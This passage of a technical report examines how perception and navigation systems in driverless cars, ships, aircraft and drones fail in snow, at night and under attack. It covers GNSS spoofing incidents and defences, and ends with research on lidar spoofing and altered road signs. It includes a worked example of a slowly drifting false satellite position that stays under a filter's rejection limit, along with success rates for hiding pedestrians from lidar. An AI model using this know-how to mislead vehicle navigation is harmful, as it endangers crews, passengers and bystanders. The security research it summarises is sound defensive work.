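Most of the additional errors in detecting people at night were misses. YOLO11m found 55% of people in clear weather and 36% at night, while the share of its "person" detections that were correct barely changed (75% and 74%). *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tested drone-detection software on clear scenes and on copies with synthetic bad weather. Missed drones also accounted for most of the drop in performance there.

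Mahin and colleagues measured calibration, the agreement between a detector's confidence and how often it is right. If a detector reports 100 objects at 80% confidence and 60 are real, the gap is 0.20. The three YOLO detectors had average gaps below 0.03 in every condition. These are good results, but the measure covers only objects that the detector reported, so YOLO11m could miss 64% of people at night and still be well calibrated.

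The study ranks Faster R-CNN, an older detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, as the most robust because it kept 80% of its clear-weather score. YOLO11m kept 75% but started higher, and still averaged a better score in bad conditions (0.51 against 0.45). An engineer would presumably prefer YOLO11m because it finds more objects. DETR, the transformer-based detector, came last, but it scored only 0.28 in clear weather, so its training settings may explain the result better than its architecture does.

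### How small errors grow in closed loop

A detector's score on separate images doesn't measure what happens when one mistake affects the next image. A driving policy that drifts off centre in snow faces distribution shift from both the weather and the car's position on the road.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get when a program learns by copying an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

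J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

Here J(π\*) is the expert's expected total cost over T steps, J(π) is the learned policy's, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert encounters.

The square comes from what can follow a mistake. Let ε_t be the probability of a wrong action at step t if the car has followed the expert until then. After a first mistake, the car may be somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at that step and every later one. The extra cost is therefore at most

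Σ ε_t (T − t + 1)

The values of ε_t add up to Tε. The sum is largest if all the risk falls on the first step, which gives Tε × T = T²ε.

With T = 100, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions per second, and ε = 0.001, the bound on extra cost is 100² × 0.001 = 10. If each mistake affected only one step, the bound would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. With compounding errors and the risk spread evenly over the steps, the worst case is about 5, or 50 times the bound without compounding.

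This is an upper limit and not a forecast. There are artificial problems in which the cost really does grow with the square of T, but a car that drifts a little can often steer back. Ross and colleagues capture this with a second bound,

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In this version, ε is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself gets into. If a mistake costs at most five steps, the extra cost is at most 5 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.5.

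Winter probably increases both ε and u. Snow on the lens raises ε, and ice raises u because even an expert can't prevent a crash if the car has started braking too late. A perception error that would be minor on dry asphalt can therefore cause a crash on ice.

Success rates also depend on episode length. In the VISTA tests, the policy trained from scratch succeeded in 63% of 6.7-second episodes after one change of conditions. If failures occur at a constant rate, it would complete a full minute without failing less than 2% of the time. A policy with 88.5% success per episode would do so about 33% of the time, which is still far below what a driverless taxi needs.

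### Training data and frozen vision models

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy for compounding errors. A policy first learns from an expert's recordings. It then drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. Engineers add these examples to the dataset, retrain the policy and repeat the process. This teaches the policy to recover from its own mistakes. The method worked in a racing game, but on real roads it requires letting an unfinished policy make mistakes. It also covers only the conditions in which the policy drives, so learning to recover on ice requires driving on ice or in a good simulation of it.

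Broader training data helps with unfamiliar conditions, though some headline figures overstate the benefit. Mallak and Maalouf report that average success rose by 11.8 points when the number of recorded drives increased from 5 to 14, but the recordings also changed from spring to summer. With summer recordings in both cases, the gain is 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%.

They also report that training on winter snow gave 98% success after one change of conditions, against 65% for training in summer. This isn't a fair comparison on which to base a case for collecting snow data, because only one environment in their results differs from the snowy training set in a single factor, and it merely replaces cars with animals. Averaged over all the changed environments, the winter-trained policy did slightly worse than the summer-trained one (50.9% against 52.4%).

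Variety in the training data seems more useful than either. Adding rural night drives to the summer data raised daytime success in the city from 60.6% to 70.1%. Adding city drives as well raised success in the rainy city to 93.1%, from 80.7% with the original data. Success fell slightly in the original environment, from 100% to 98.9%, and on the snowy road, from 99.1% to 94.1%.

Architecture also mattered. With the same training data, a simple fully connected network averaged 36.9% and a convolutional network, which detects local patterns, averaged 40.4%. A vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to each other, reached 57.2%. Giving the transformer 16 frames instead of one lowered this to 49.2%. The paper reports that such multi-frame policies resist the first change well, but this one succeeded only 61% of the time in its own training environment, so its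 success rate had less room to fall.

Average success rose most when the transformer received its input from a frozen vision model instead of learning directly from pixels. It reached 84.0% with DINO, 86.4% with CLIP and 88.5% with BLIP-2, all general-purpose models trained on large image collections.

*The Constant Eye* provides the clearest evidence that freezing itself matters. It compared two versions of the LTF planner that used the same DINOv3 network, one frozen and the other fine-tuned on driving data. Both scored 86.4 on the original scenes, but in the new styles the fine-tuned version fell to 79.9 and the frozen one only to 84.5. Fine-tuning apparently lets the network learn shortcuts that work only in the training images. The fine-tuned version scored slightly higher on NAVSIM's standard test, at 86.8 against 86.4, so selecting a planner by that test alone would favor the version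 that is less robust to style changes.

It is less clear how far this carries over to truly unusual conditions, because general-purpose vision models have probably been trained on many pictures of snow and dusk. These conditions would then be new to the planner but not to the network that supplies its input. The policies were also too slow to keep up with VISTA, which supplies a frame every 33 milliseconds. The DINO policy needed about 40 milliseconds per decision and the BLIP-2 policy about 2.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres.

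### Does synthetic snow predict real snow?

Real blizzards are rare and hard to label, so many tests use artificial snow. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) checked whether models that do well in artificial conditions also do well in real ones. They took models that label every pixel of a street image, all trained on the same clear-weather dataset, and scored them on synthetic effects and on real ACDC images.

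Of the three synthetic conditions, snow was the best stand-in for the real thing, even though it doesn't look much like real snow to a person. The correlation between synthetic and real scores was 0.867 for snow, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. It was only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 for night, which was simulated by changing an image's brightness.

However, the losses can differ in size even when the correlation is high. If every model lost 10 points in synthetic snow and 30 in real snow, the correlation would still be perfect. An engineer can therefore use synthetic snow to choose between models, but not to estimate how often the chosen one will fail in a real storm. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) similarly calls for checking both the physical rain and the resulting perception errors against real data before treating a test in artificial rain as evidence.

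In *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected real winter data on about 700 kilometres of roads in Beijing and paired it with simulated versions. They point out that existing simulated benchmarks omit frozen sensors and parked cars under a layer of snow. A taxi in Denver would be likely to meet both conditions, which can last for days after the snow stops falling.

Synthetic snow works best as a supplement to real training data. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) tested lidar detectors on real snow scans from Canada. Detectors trained only on clear weather did very poorly. Adding simulated snow helped, especially in combination with real Canadian scans, though some of the gain from the real scans may come from the detectors adapting to that particular lidar and those streets. *WILD SAM* (2026) found that synthetic data alone sometimes slightly reduced accuracy, but that for snow it could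 help as much as augmented frames based on real weather. Heavier simulated snowfall improved the results only up to a point.

Even training on real snow may not prepare a detector for heavier snow. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) trained detectors on real data from clear weather and light snow, then tested them in real heavy snow. Its method beat an earlier one by 9 points of average precision in locating objects in three dimensions. A gap that large between two detectors trained on the same data suggests that good results in light snow aren't enough to predict how a detector will do in heavy snow.

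## False satellite positions: ships, aircraft, drones and cars

Snow and darkness barely affect satellite positioning, because its radio signals pass through cloud and falling snow with little loss. Its main weakness is that a receiver can accept a false signal as real and pass a wrong position to every system that depends on the receiver.

Most satellite receivers and navigation filters use equations written by engineers rather than learned from data. The equations assume that the signals come from satellites and that their errors are small, random and average out to zero. Spoofing breaks these assumptions, which held for the signals engineers tested the equipment on, so a false signal is still a distribution shift.

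### Position from signal timing

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies this by the speed of light to get the distance. The satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, so a signal from directly overhead takes about 67 milliseconds to arrive. One distance places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around that satellite. Three such spheres generally meet at two points, only one of which is near the Earth's surface.

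The receiver's own clock complicates this, because an error of one microsecond adds 300 metres to every distance. Receivers therefore treat the clock error as another unknown. For a satellite at position sᵢ, the measured distance is

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + cb

where x is the receiver's position and b is its clock error. Position has three coordinates, so there are four unknowns, and the receiver needs four satellites to solve for them.

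These equations don't depend on who sent the signals. Hunt writes in *GPS jamming is emerging as an increasingly prevalent — and troubling — weapon* that the format of open civilian signals is public, and that until recently only military signals had security features. The real signals are also very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, explains in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* that a spoofer imitates all the satellites at once from a single antenna. A receiver that tracks more than four satellites can check whether their distances agree, which helps it find one faulty satellite, but a complete set of false signals can pass this check by agreeing on a false position.

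A jammed receiver usually stops giving a position. The system can detect this, so engineers can plan for it. A spoofed receiver keeps giving positions that look valid. Admiralty (2025), in guidance for navigators, notes that a false signal can also give the correct position but the wrong time, which matters because ships' clocks and radios use satellite time. Many incident counts combine jamming and spoofing.

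### How a filter accepts a slow drift

Vehicles rarely steer by raw satellite positions. A navigation filter first predicts the vehicle's position from its last estimate and its motion. It then compares the prediction with the new satellite position, called a fix, and corrects its estimate by a fraction of the difference:

new estimate = prediction + K × (fix − prediction)

The gain K is larger when the prediction is uncertain or the fix is precise. Most filters also reject fixes that are too far from the prediction. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) describes a common test. The filter squares the difference between the fix and the prediction, divides the square by the expected variance, and rejects the fix if the result exceeds 3.841. In one dimension, this limit is 1.96 standard deviations, so the filter rejects about 5% of correct fixes.

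A ship's filter might have a gain of 0.2 and reject any fix more than 6 metres from the predicted position. If a false signal suddenly puts the fix 100 metres east of that position, the filter rejects it.

Now suppose the false position moves away from the true one by only 0.5 metres per step, and ignore ordinary noise. The first mismatch is 0.5 metres. The filter corrects its estimate by 0.1 metres, which leaves a gap of 0.4 metres. By the next step the false position has moved another 0.5 metres, so the mismatch is 0.9 metres. In general,

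next mismatch = 0.8 × current mismatch + 0.5

The next values are 1.22 and 1.48 metres, and the mismatch m levels off when m = 0.8m + 0.5, which gives m = 2.5 metres. This is well under the 6-metre limit, so no alarm sounds. After 200 steps the false position is 100 metres off, and the filter's estimate, which trails it by 2 metres, is 98 metres off.

The check fails because each prediction is based on earlier false fixes. It detects abrupt changes in the reported position, so it misses errors that grow gradually. It would also hinder recovery. If the real signal returned after step 200, the filter would reject its first fix because it would be about 98 metres from the prediction.

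Lowering the limit is a poor remedy. The 6-metre limit is set at 1.96 standard deviations, so the mismatches of correct fixes have a standard deviation of about 3.1 metres. A limit of 2.5 metres would reject about 41% of correct fixes.

Averaging the mismatches works better, because those from a correct signal should cancel out. Over 25 steps, their average should usually stay within about 1.2 metres of zero, so a steady mismatch of 2.5 metres stands out. Bhatti and Humphreys' *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* proposes a detector for ships based on such mismatches, and also shows that a false drift can pass for a slowly changing ocean current. A filter that estimates the current can absorb a steady drift into that estimate, which shrinks the mismatch towards zero and makes the drift much harder to detect.

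### An independent reference

A position from a source that doesn't use satellites exposes the drift more directly. Suppose the ship uses radar to measure its position relative to a charted lighthouse, with a typical error of 10 metres, and an alarm sounds when the radar and filter positions differ by 30 metres. In the example, the filter's error reaches 30 metres after about 64 steps. The radar position can be useful even if it is much less accurate than a good satellite fix, because the false signal doesn't affect it.

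Ships broadcast their satellite positions to each other through the automatic identification system (AIS). After the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025, the tracking company Pole Star Global compared the ship's AIS positions with a satellite image of it from 10 May, which the shipping news site gCaptain published. The company attributed a group of AIS positions further south to likely interference rather than the ship's movement.

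A car can check its satellite position against lidar and cameras. An attacker can give those sensors false inputs too, but that takes different methods, so the false radio signal that misleads the satellite receiver doesn't also corrupt them.

### The Texas trials of 2012 and 2013

Humphreys's group at the University of Texas gave the first public demonstrations of GPS spoofing on moving vehicles. In summer 2012 the group made a small robotic helicopter drop towards the ground in an empty football stadium in Austin. A few days later they took control of the university's $80,000 drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, according to a *Popular Science* article reproduced by the university's Radionavigation Lab. The US Department of Homeland Security had offered universities a chance to test ideas about civilian GPS vulnerabilities at the range, according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys'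 Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs*.

In June 2013 the owners of a yacht, the White Rose of Drachs, invited the group aboard for a voyage from Monaco to Rhodes. Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course* reports that the 213-foot (65-metre) yacht went hundreds of yards off course with no alarm and no sign of the change on its monitors. In a slow drift like this one, the navigation system steers to keep the reported position on the planned line, so the display can look correct while the ship leaves that line. In University of Texas at Austin's *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013), Humphreys said that before the experiment he hadn't known how possible this was or how hard it was to detect.

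These trials involved willing hosts and a group of specialists, so they show that spoofing is possible but provide little evidence of how often it happens.

### What ship-tracking data can detect

Real-world interference usually looks much cruder. Humphreys told Scientific American that the first spoofing outside a laboratory or trial appeared in 2016 around sites linked to Vladimir Putin's travels, probably as protection against drones. The reported positions of nearby ships suddenly jump to airports or move in circles over land.

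Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, searched for these patterns in AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Their program, which also uses a Kalman filter, flags a report if its position is more than 5 km from the filter's prediction, implies a speed above 60 knots, or is on land. It counts an episode only when at least 70% of the reports in a 30-minute window are flagged. It then looks for places where many ships have episodes at once, since a faulty transponder or a crew hiding its location affects only one ship.

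They found 31 hotspots, at least 22 with strong evidence of spoofing. The detection method suits interference that affects a whole region, but the ship in the example, 98 metres off after 200 steps, would never trigger it. Slow drift may therefore be rare at sea, or common but missing from the data. Lowering the threshold to find out would be difficult because, as Raymaker and colleagues note, harmless errors can reach hundreds of metres.

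### Long Beach and the Gulf in 2026

Late on 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching the Port of Long Beach in California radioed the local traffic service to report GPS outages. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, found that AIS data from at least seven vessels showed position jumps. One container ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots, which suggests that the ship broadcast its positions without any plausibility check. Another vessel stopped transmitting AIS data for nearly an hour. The disturbance covered an area more than 100 miles across, including the lanes that separate ships entering and leaving the port.

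All the ships reached port safely, helped by good visibility and the short duration of the event. According to the local harbor safety committee's minutes, the likely cause was a GPS test, and Haley and Goward also consider a test at the Point Mugu sea range the most likely source. The jumps were consistent with spoofing but don't prove it, because a receiver that is losing the real signals can also compute wrong positions. In either case, an automatic navigation system would have received wrong positions, even without an attack.

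The disruption in the Persian Gulf was much larger. Hunt reports that the shipping intelligence firm Windward counted more than 1,100 commercial ships affected by interference within 24 hours of the first US-Israeli strikes on Iran, on 28 February 2026. Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 1,735 interference events affecting 655 vessels up to 3 March, with each event typically lasting three to four hours. The second count covers more days but far fewer ships, so the two firms must differ in coverage or in what they count as interference. Both counts are best read as rough measures of scale.

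Many crews could tell that their own position was wrong because the screen showed them on land. The false positions of other ships were more dangerous. Between 130 and 150 ships normally pass through the Strait of Hormuz each day, and it is only 21 miles wide at its narrowest. AIS is meant to help them avoid each other, but it broadcasts whatever position each ship's satellite receiver supplies, so even a ship with a working receiver could see false positions for the vessels around it.

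It is not certain who was responsible. Humphreys told Scientific American he was "quite certain" that Iran was spoofing in the strait. The Radionavigation Lab's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026) says both sides were probably interfering with signals, and suggests that Gulf states might disrupt signals along their own shores to divert drones. These views are compatible, and in both cases the commercial ships were not the intended targets.

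### Groundings, collisions and the systems on board

The Royal Institute of Navigation, a British professional body, published a report on interference at sea in January 2026. Its announcement, reproduced in RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in Maritime* (2026), refers to at least two collisions and groundings in 2025 that mainstream media linked to interference. In Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* (2026), the institute's director, Ramsey Faragher, later gave a more specific count of two groundings and one collision, which cost close to $100 million in total.

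The evidence on individual accidents is weaker than these figures suggest. In the best-known case, the grounding of the MSC Antonia, the ship's displayed position jumped hundreds of miles south, the crew became disoriented, and the salvage took more than five weeks, according to Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea*. Raymaker and colleagues found the same spoofing pattern at the same place in January, months before the grounding. But the operator had not publicly confirmed spoofing as the cause, as Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes, and the attribution comes from outside analysts.

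The role of interference in other accidents is similarly uncertain. The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Sent Bangladeshi Bulker Aground in Baltic* (2025) relies on Bangladeshi media for its account of the Meghna Princess, which struck a rock near the Russian port of Ust-Luga in December 2024. The headline attributes the grounding to jamming, but the caption to the ship's track describes spoofing. Faragher and a Windward analyst considered interference a likely factor in the collision of two oil tankers, the Adalynn and the Front Eagle, off the United Arab Emirates in June 2025. The Front Eagle's operator called the collision a "navigational" incident.

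A rejection limit catches a jump of hundreds of miles, so the slow-drift example doesn't explain the MSC Antonia. A ship that rejects a bad position still needs another way to find its real one. Crews usually use radar and look out of the window, which is probably why so few of the affected ships have had accidents. A ship without a crew would need a substitute for both.

Many of the instruments that might provide one also depend on satellites. The institute reported that satellite receivers are connected to radar, radios, speed logs and ship's clocks, several of which don't need satellite data for their main job. According to Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf*, 212 of the 271 respondents to the institute's survey had experienced interference. Respondents reported effects on AIS (75%), electronic charts (70%) and radar (51%). This is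 common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components that designers assumed would fail independently.

The survey doesn't measure how often ships in general encounter interference, since 61% of respondents worked on tankers, many of which presumably sail through the worst areas. Among respondents, 27% were not confident that their systems could easily detect spoofing, and 20% were not confident about jamming. In 20% of cases, satellite receivers needed a manual adjustment or a restart to recover fully. The survey gives no reason, but one possible cause is a filter that rejects correct fixes after a long drift.

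### Aircraft that take their heading from satellites

Aircraft have more backup instruments than most ships, but false positions still cause trouble. A commercial pilot told Hunt about map displays that shifted by up to a mile and about false commands to "pull up". A terrain-alert system can give this warning when the false position corresponds to a mountain on its stored map. EASA, the European aviation regulator, stresses in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026) that the aircraft remains fully controllable.

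That reassurance depends on which instruments the controls use. Romano, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft*, simulated an autonomous aircraft that received false positions tracing circles and polygons, patterns that now occur in several parts of the world. They varied which quantities the flight controls took from satellites (horizontal position, velocity, altitude and heading). With these patterns, only versions that took their heading from satellites crashed, though versions with an independent heading could still go to the wrong place.

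A false position mainly sends an aircraft the wrong way, but a false heading corrupts the calculation that keeps it flying steadily. If the controls calculate heading from successive positions, false positions that trace a circle make them respond to a turn the aircraft isn't making.

The simulation probably overstates the danger to real aircraft. It modeled an F-16 fighter without sensor fusion or cross-checks, and its signals were either completely genuine or completely false. Its results are still a good reason to fit a drone with an independent compass or gyroscope, even if the drone has nothing else to check its position against.

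### Fused localization in driverless cars

Driverless cars combine satellite positions with inertial measurements and lidar-to-map matching, so a false satellite position should have limited influence. Shen and colleagues tested this on the localization program of Apollo, Baidu's driving system, using recorded sensor data. In 71% of the worst-case results, false positions moved the program's estimate by less than 50 cm. A car on a local road had to be more than 90 cm off to leave the road.

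In a few cases, however, the estimate was more than 2 metres off. The false satellite position had become the dominant input, and the filter rejected the other sources as outliers. This is a more dangerous form of the recovery problem in the ship example, because the filter discarded correct information. It happened only when sensor noise and inaccuracies in the filter's algorithms made its estimate relatively uncertain.

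Such periods were common enough to matter. In longer attempts, with settings suited to each recording, Shen and colleagues pushed the position estimate off the road at least 97% of the time on all six recorded drives. Their 2020 study tested mainly one program and assumed an attacker with close control over the false position, so these figures aren't a failure rate for today's driverless taxis. But they show that adding sensors isn't enough if the fusion rule can exclude the correct ones. Snow could plausibly make this worse, since it disturbs the lidar matching that ought to contradict a false satellite position.

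Shen and colleagues explain that in the designs they considered, perception only detects obstacles and localization alone determines whether the car is leaving the road. The car could therefore detect every object around it correctly and still drive off the road. A separate check for lane markings or road edges might catch the position error before the car leaves its lane.

### Authentication and several antennas

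Signal authentication addresses the weakness most directly. Since 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have let receivers check that the data they receive is genuine. But the check covers the content of the message, and a receiver computes its position from arrival times, so spoofing is harder but still possible. Authentication also can't restore a real signal that a stronger one has drowned out. At best, spoofing then has the same effect as jamming, which is still an improvement because the system can detect that it has no position.

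Old equipment limits how much this helps. Humphreys estimates that ships' receivers are about 15 years out of date, and some use only one frequency from the American GPS satellites. A phone often has a better receiver, but he told Scientific American that insurers might refuse to pay after a collision if the crew had relied on unapproved equipment.

Several antennas can reveal that all the signals come from one place. Suppose a ship has two antennas 50 metres apart, each with its own receiver. Real signals arrive from many directions, so the receivers compute positions 50 metres apart. Signals from a single transmitter have the same relative delays at both antennas, so both receivers compute the same position, which is easy to detect. The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship* (2017) recommended two widely separated antennas because an attacker would have to deceive both consistently.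 This seems to be one of the best defences for large ships, but a small drone has little room to separate antennas.

Small drones therefore need a different defence. ASSURE's *Best Engineering Practices for Automated Systems* (2025), a report sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes their off-the-shelf sensors as "relatively easily spoofed" and recommends watermarking as a baseline defence. Watermarking generally means that the drone adds small random changes to its own commands and checks whether its sensors register the resulting movements. A false signal prepared without knowledge of those changes won't match the movements.

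### Inertial sensors and other radio signals

Inertial sensors work entirely inside the vehicle, so a false radio signal can't reach them. Their weakness is that small errors accumulate. A constant error a in measured acceleration produces a position error of

½at²

after time t. With an error of 0.001 m/s², the position is off by 1.8 metres after one minute and about 180 metres after ten.

If each step in the ship example lasts one second, the false position is 100 metres off after 200 seconds, when the inertial error would be about 20 metres. Comparing the two positions would therefore reveal the drift, but only if the inertial position were calculated without satellite fixes. Most navigation filters continually use those fixes to correct the inertial position, so it would drift with the false signal. A designer needs to keep an uncorrected copy for comparison, which is useful only until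 its own error grows too large.

Vehicles can also find their position from radio signals that weren't designed for navigation. Zak Kassas, an electrical engineer at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that his laboratory used signals from mobile phone towers to drive a vehicle nearly five kilometres in the Mojave Desert while GPS was jammed, with an error of a couple of metres. A ship far from shore is out of range of phone towers and would have to use satellites built for other purposes.

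### Matching camera views to maps

A vehicle can also estimate its position with a camera, without any radio signal. In visual place recognition, a program converts each image in a stored map into a list of numbers that summarizes its appearance. It does the same with the live camera image and picks the stored image whose numbers are closest. The vehicle uses that image's location as its position estimate, which it can compare with its satellite fix.

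Unlike satellite positioning, the method is vulnerable to distribution shift, because its map was recorded on particular days. The Belfer Center's *Navigating Without GPS* lists cloud cover, dramatic changes in lighting and seasonal variation as conditions that make the method fail. Snow hides paths and field boundaries, lakes freeze, and trees lose the leaves that covered the ground in summer.

A hypothetical drone finds its position by matching its camera view to map images recorded in July, choosing the image with the smallest distance from the view. In summer, its view of a field has a distance of 0.2 from the correct image and 0.9 from an image of a pale gravel quarry. Snow makes the field pale and featureless, which changes the distances to 0.8 and 0.7, so the program places the drone at the quarry. Rejecting every match with a distance above 0.5 would prevent this mistake but leave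 the drone without a position from its camera.

Researchers often measure this effect with video of the Nordland railway in Norway, filmed in all four seasons. Programs that match single frames typically do much worse between summer and winter than between seasons that look alike. Matching a sequence of frames recovers much of the loss, because several weak matches in the right order are unlikely to be a coincidence. But a train is an unusually easy case because it passes every point on the same track and facing the same way, whereas a drone may approach a snowy field from any direction and at a different height.

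A separate winter map helps, although fresh snow, old snow and a partial thaw all look different. Vision models with frozen weights might also help, since they made driving planners more robust to new visual styles, but finding a location is a different task because it requires telling similar places apart.

The Belfer Center paper proposes a sequence of fallbacks instead. Its demonstration program tries camera matching first, then terrain height, then variations in the Earth's magnetic field, and finally inertial sensors alone. In one simulated flight of 44 legs under complete cloud cover, the camera supplied no positions, terrain matching supplied 31 and magnetic matching 10. The drone relied on inertial sensors for the other three.

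The idea is sensible, but this result is weak evidence for it. The program gives each method a preset chance of success (about 78% for terrain matching and 88% for magnetic matching), which largely explains the high number of fixes. The simulated route also crossed Pratas, a low coral atoll in the South China Sea, although the paper describes terrain matching as poor over flat regions. The simulation uses live cloud cover and wind, but its description mentions no seasonal changes in the ground below, and the paper leaves spoofed signals for future work.

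## False lidar returns and altered road signs

In staged tests, researchers have used false light to mislead vehicles about their surroundings, either by adding and removing objects in a lidar scan or by changing what a camera sees on a road sign. The lidar attacks worked first on a fixed sensor in a laboratory and later on a car driving at 60 km/h, but most of the sign attacks that worked on academic software failed on commercial cars.

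### How light misleads a lidar or a camera

A basic lidar can't distinguish reflections of its own pulses from light sent by another device. If a suitable pulse arrives 67 nanoseconds after the lidar fired, the lidar records a point 10 metres away in the direction it was scanning, even if the road there is empty. Enough false points in the shape of a car's rear end can make the object detector report a car.

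False laser pulses can also hide a real object. If stronger false pulses replace the echoes from a pedestrian, the lidar records that person's points at random distances. The detector then finds no person-shaped cluster and misses the pedestrian.

Simpler attacks can fool cameras. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes an experiment in which a vehicle interpreted projected traffic signs as real. A good projection of a stop sign is in-distribution for the classifier, and "stop sign" is a reasonable label for the image. A monitor that checks for unfamiliar inputs may therefore not flag it.

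A person still reads an altered road sign correctly, but the pattern printed on it lowers the classifier's score for the right label or raises its score for a wrong one.

### Why rarity offers no protection

Snow also disturbs an image, but an attacker can choose changes to a road sign that exploit the classifier's weaknesses.

Suppose a classifier decides between "stop sign" and "speed limit" by multiplying each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight and adding up the results. Every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. If noise moves each pixel up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically shifts by

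0.01 × 0.05 × √10,000 = 0.05

Someone who knows the weights can choose the direction for each pixel so that nothing cancels. The shift is then

0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5

If the right answer leads by 3, random noise of this strength will almost never change the result, but the chosen pattern will. The odds of noise producing that exact pattern are 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so ordinary driving would almost certainly never reveal the problem.

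Real networks aren't this simple, and a pattern on a real sign has to work from several distances and angles and in changing light. The pattern is usually much more visible than a 1% change in brightness. Attackers also rarely know the weights of a commercial system, so they usually search for a pattern that works on a publicly available model and hope it also works on the target, an effect researchers call transfer. Much of the disagreement about how dangerous altered signs are is about how often transfer succeeds.

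Objects can exploit a lidar detector in the same way without false light. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes a specially shaped object that hid a whole vehicle from lidar perception 80% of the time when placed on its roof.

### Lidar attacks from 2019 to 2024

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, first applied an earlier spoofing method to Baidu's Apollo. According to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020), they concluded that the learned detector made the attack difficult. They then searched for arrangements of false points that the detector would register as an obstacle, and claimed a 75% success rate. The false obstacle appeared 2 to 8 metres in front of the car.

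An earlier lidar spoofing attack could add only about 60 false points to a scan. Sun, Cao and colleagues raised this to 200 in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020). A real car close ahead produces around 2,000 points, so both attacks depended on detectors that would report a car from a small fraction of that number. Because attackers could add so few points, several proposed defences looked for objects with too few points or the wrong shape.

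In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) removed that limit for one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. With better equipment, they placed more than 6,000 false points in its scan, enough to draw a complete car, but it was the only lidar they measured on which they could choose the shape. Earlier studies had used the VLP-16 almost exclusively, so their results came mostly from an unusually easy target.

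The study covered nine lidars, and most of the newer ones had features that disrupted the attack. Some vary the timing of their pulses, and others use pulse fingerprinting, which gives each measurement a recognisable pattern so that the lidar can reject echoes that don't match. Manufacturers added both features to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other, and the protection against attackers was a side effect.

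Hiding an object from lidar takes much less control than faking one, because scattered false points are enough. In a stationary outdoor test, Sato and colleagues hid five cars from Apollo's lidar detector for more than ten seconds.

They then simulated the effect on a car running Apollo. The car drove at 40 km/h towards a stationary one, and the attack began only when the gap had shrunk to a set length. The table gives the number of collisions in ten runs.

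| Lidar | Protective feature | Attack from 10 m | From 15 m | From 17 m | From 18–20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 0 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| VLP-32c | Fires two pulses at once | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Helios | Varied timing | 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| XT32 | Fingerprinting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Attacks that began when the car was 10 metres from the obstacle were almost always too late. A car needs about 9 metres to stop from 40 km/h on dry asphalt, so it had presumably already started braking.

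### The trials at road speed

None of this involved a moving target. A car's lidar is small and far from the attacker, and *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) still describes laser spoofing as hard to sustain against moving vehicles because it requires precise aim and continuous interaction with the sensor.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a system to overcome this and described it in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented at a security conference in February 2025. On a private test road, a person drove a lidar-equipped car at up to 60 km/h past a pedestrian standing two metres from the lane. The attack began from about 110 metres away.

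The attack on the Livox Horizon, a newer lidar without fingerprinting, had a success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian. The team also tried a revised attack on the Hesai AT128, which has fingerprinting. Detectors sometimes miss pedestrians even when there is no attack, so the table compares the miss rates under attack at 60 km/h with those without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attack | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attack | AT128, no attack |
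|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

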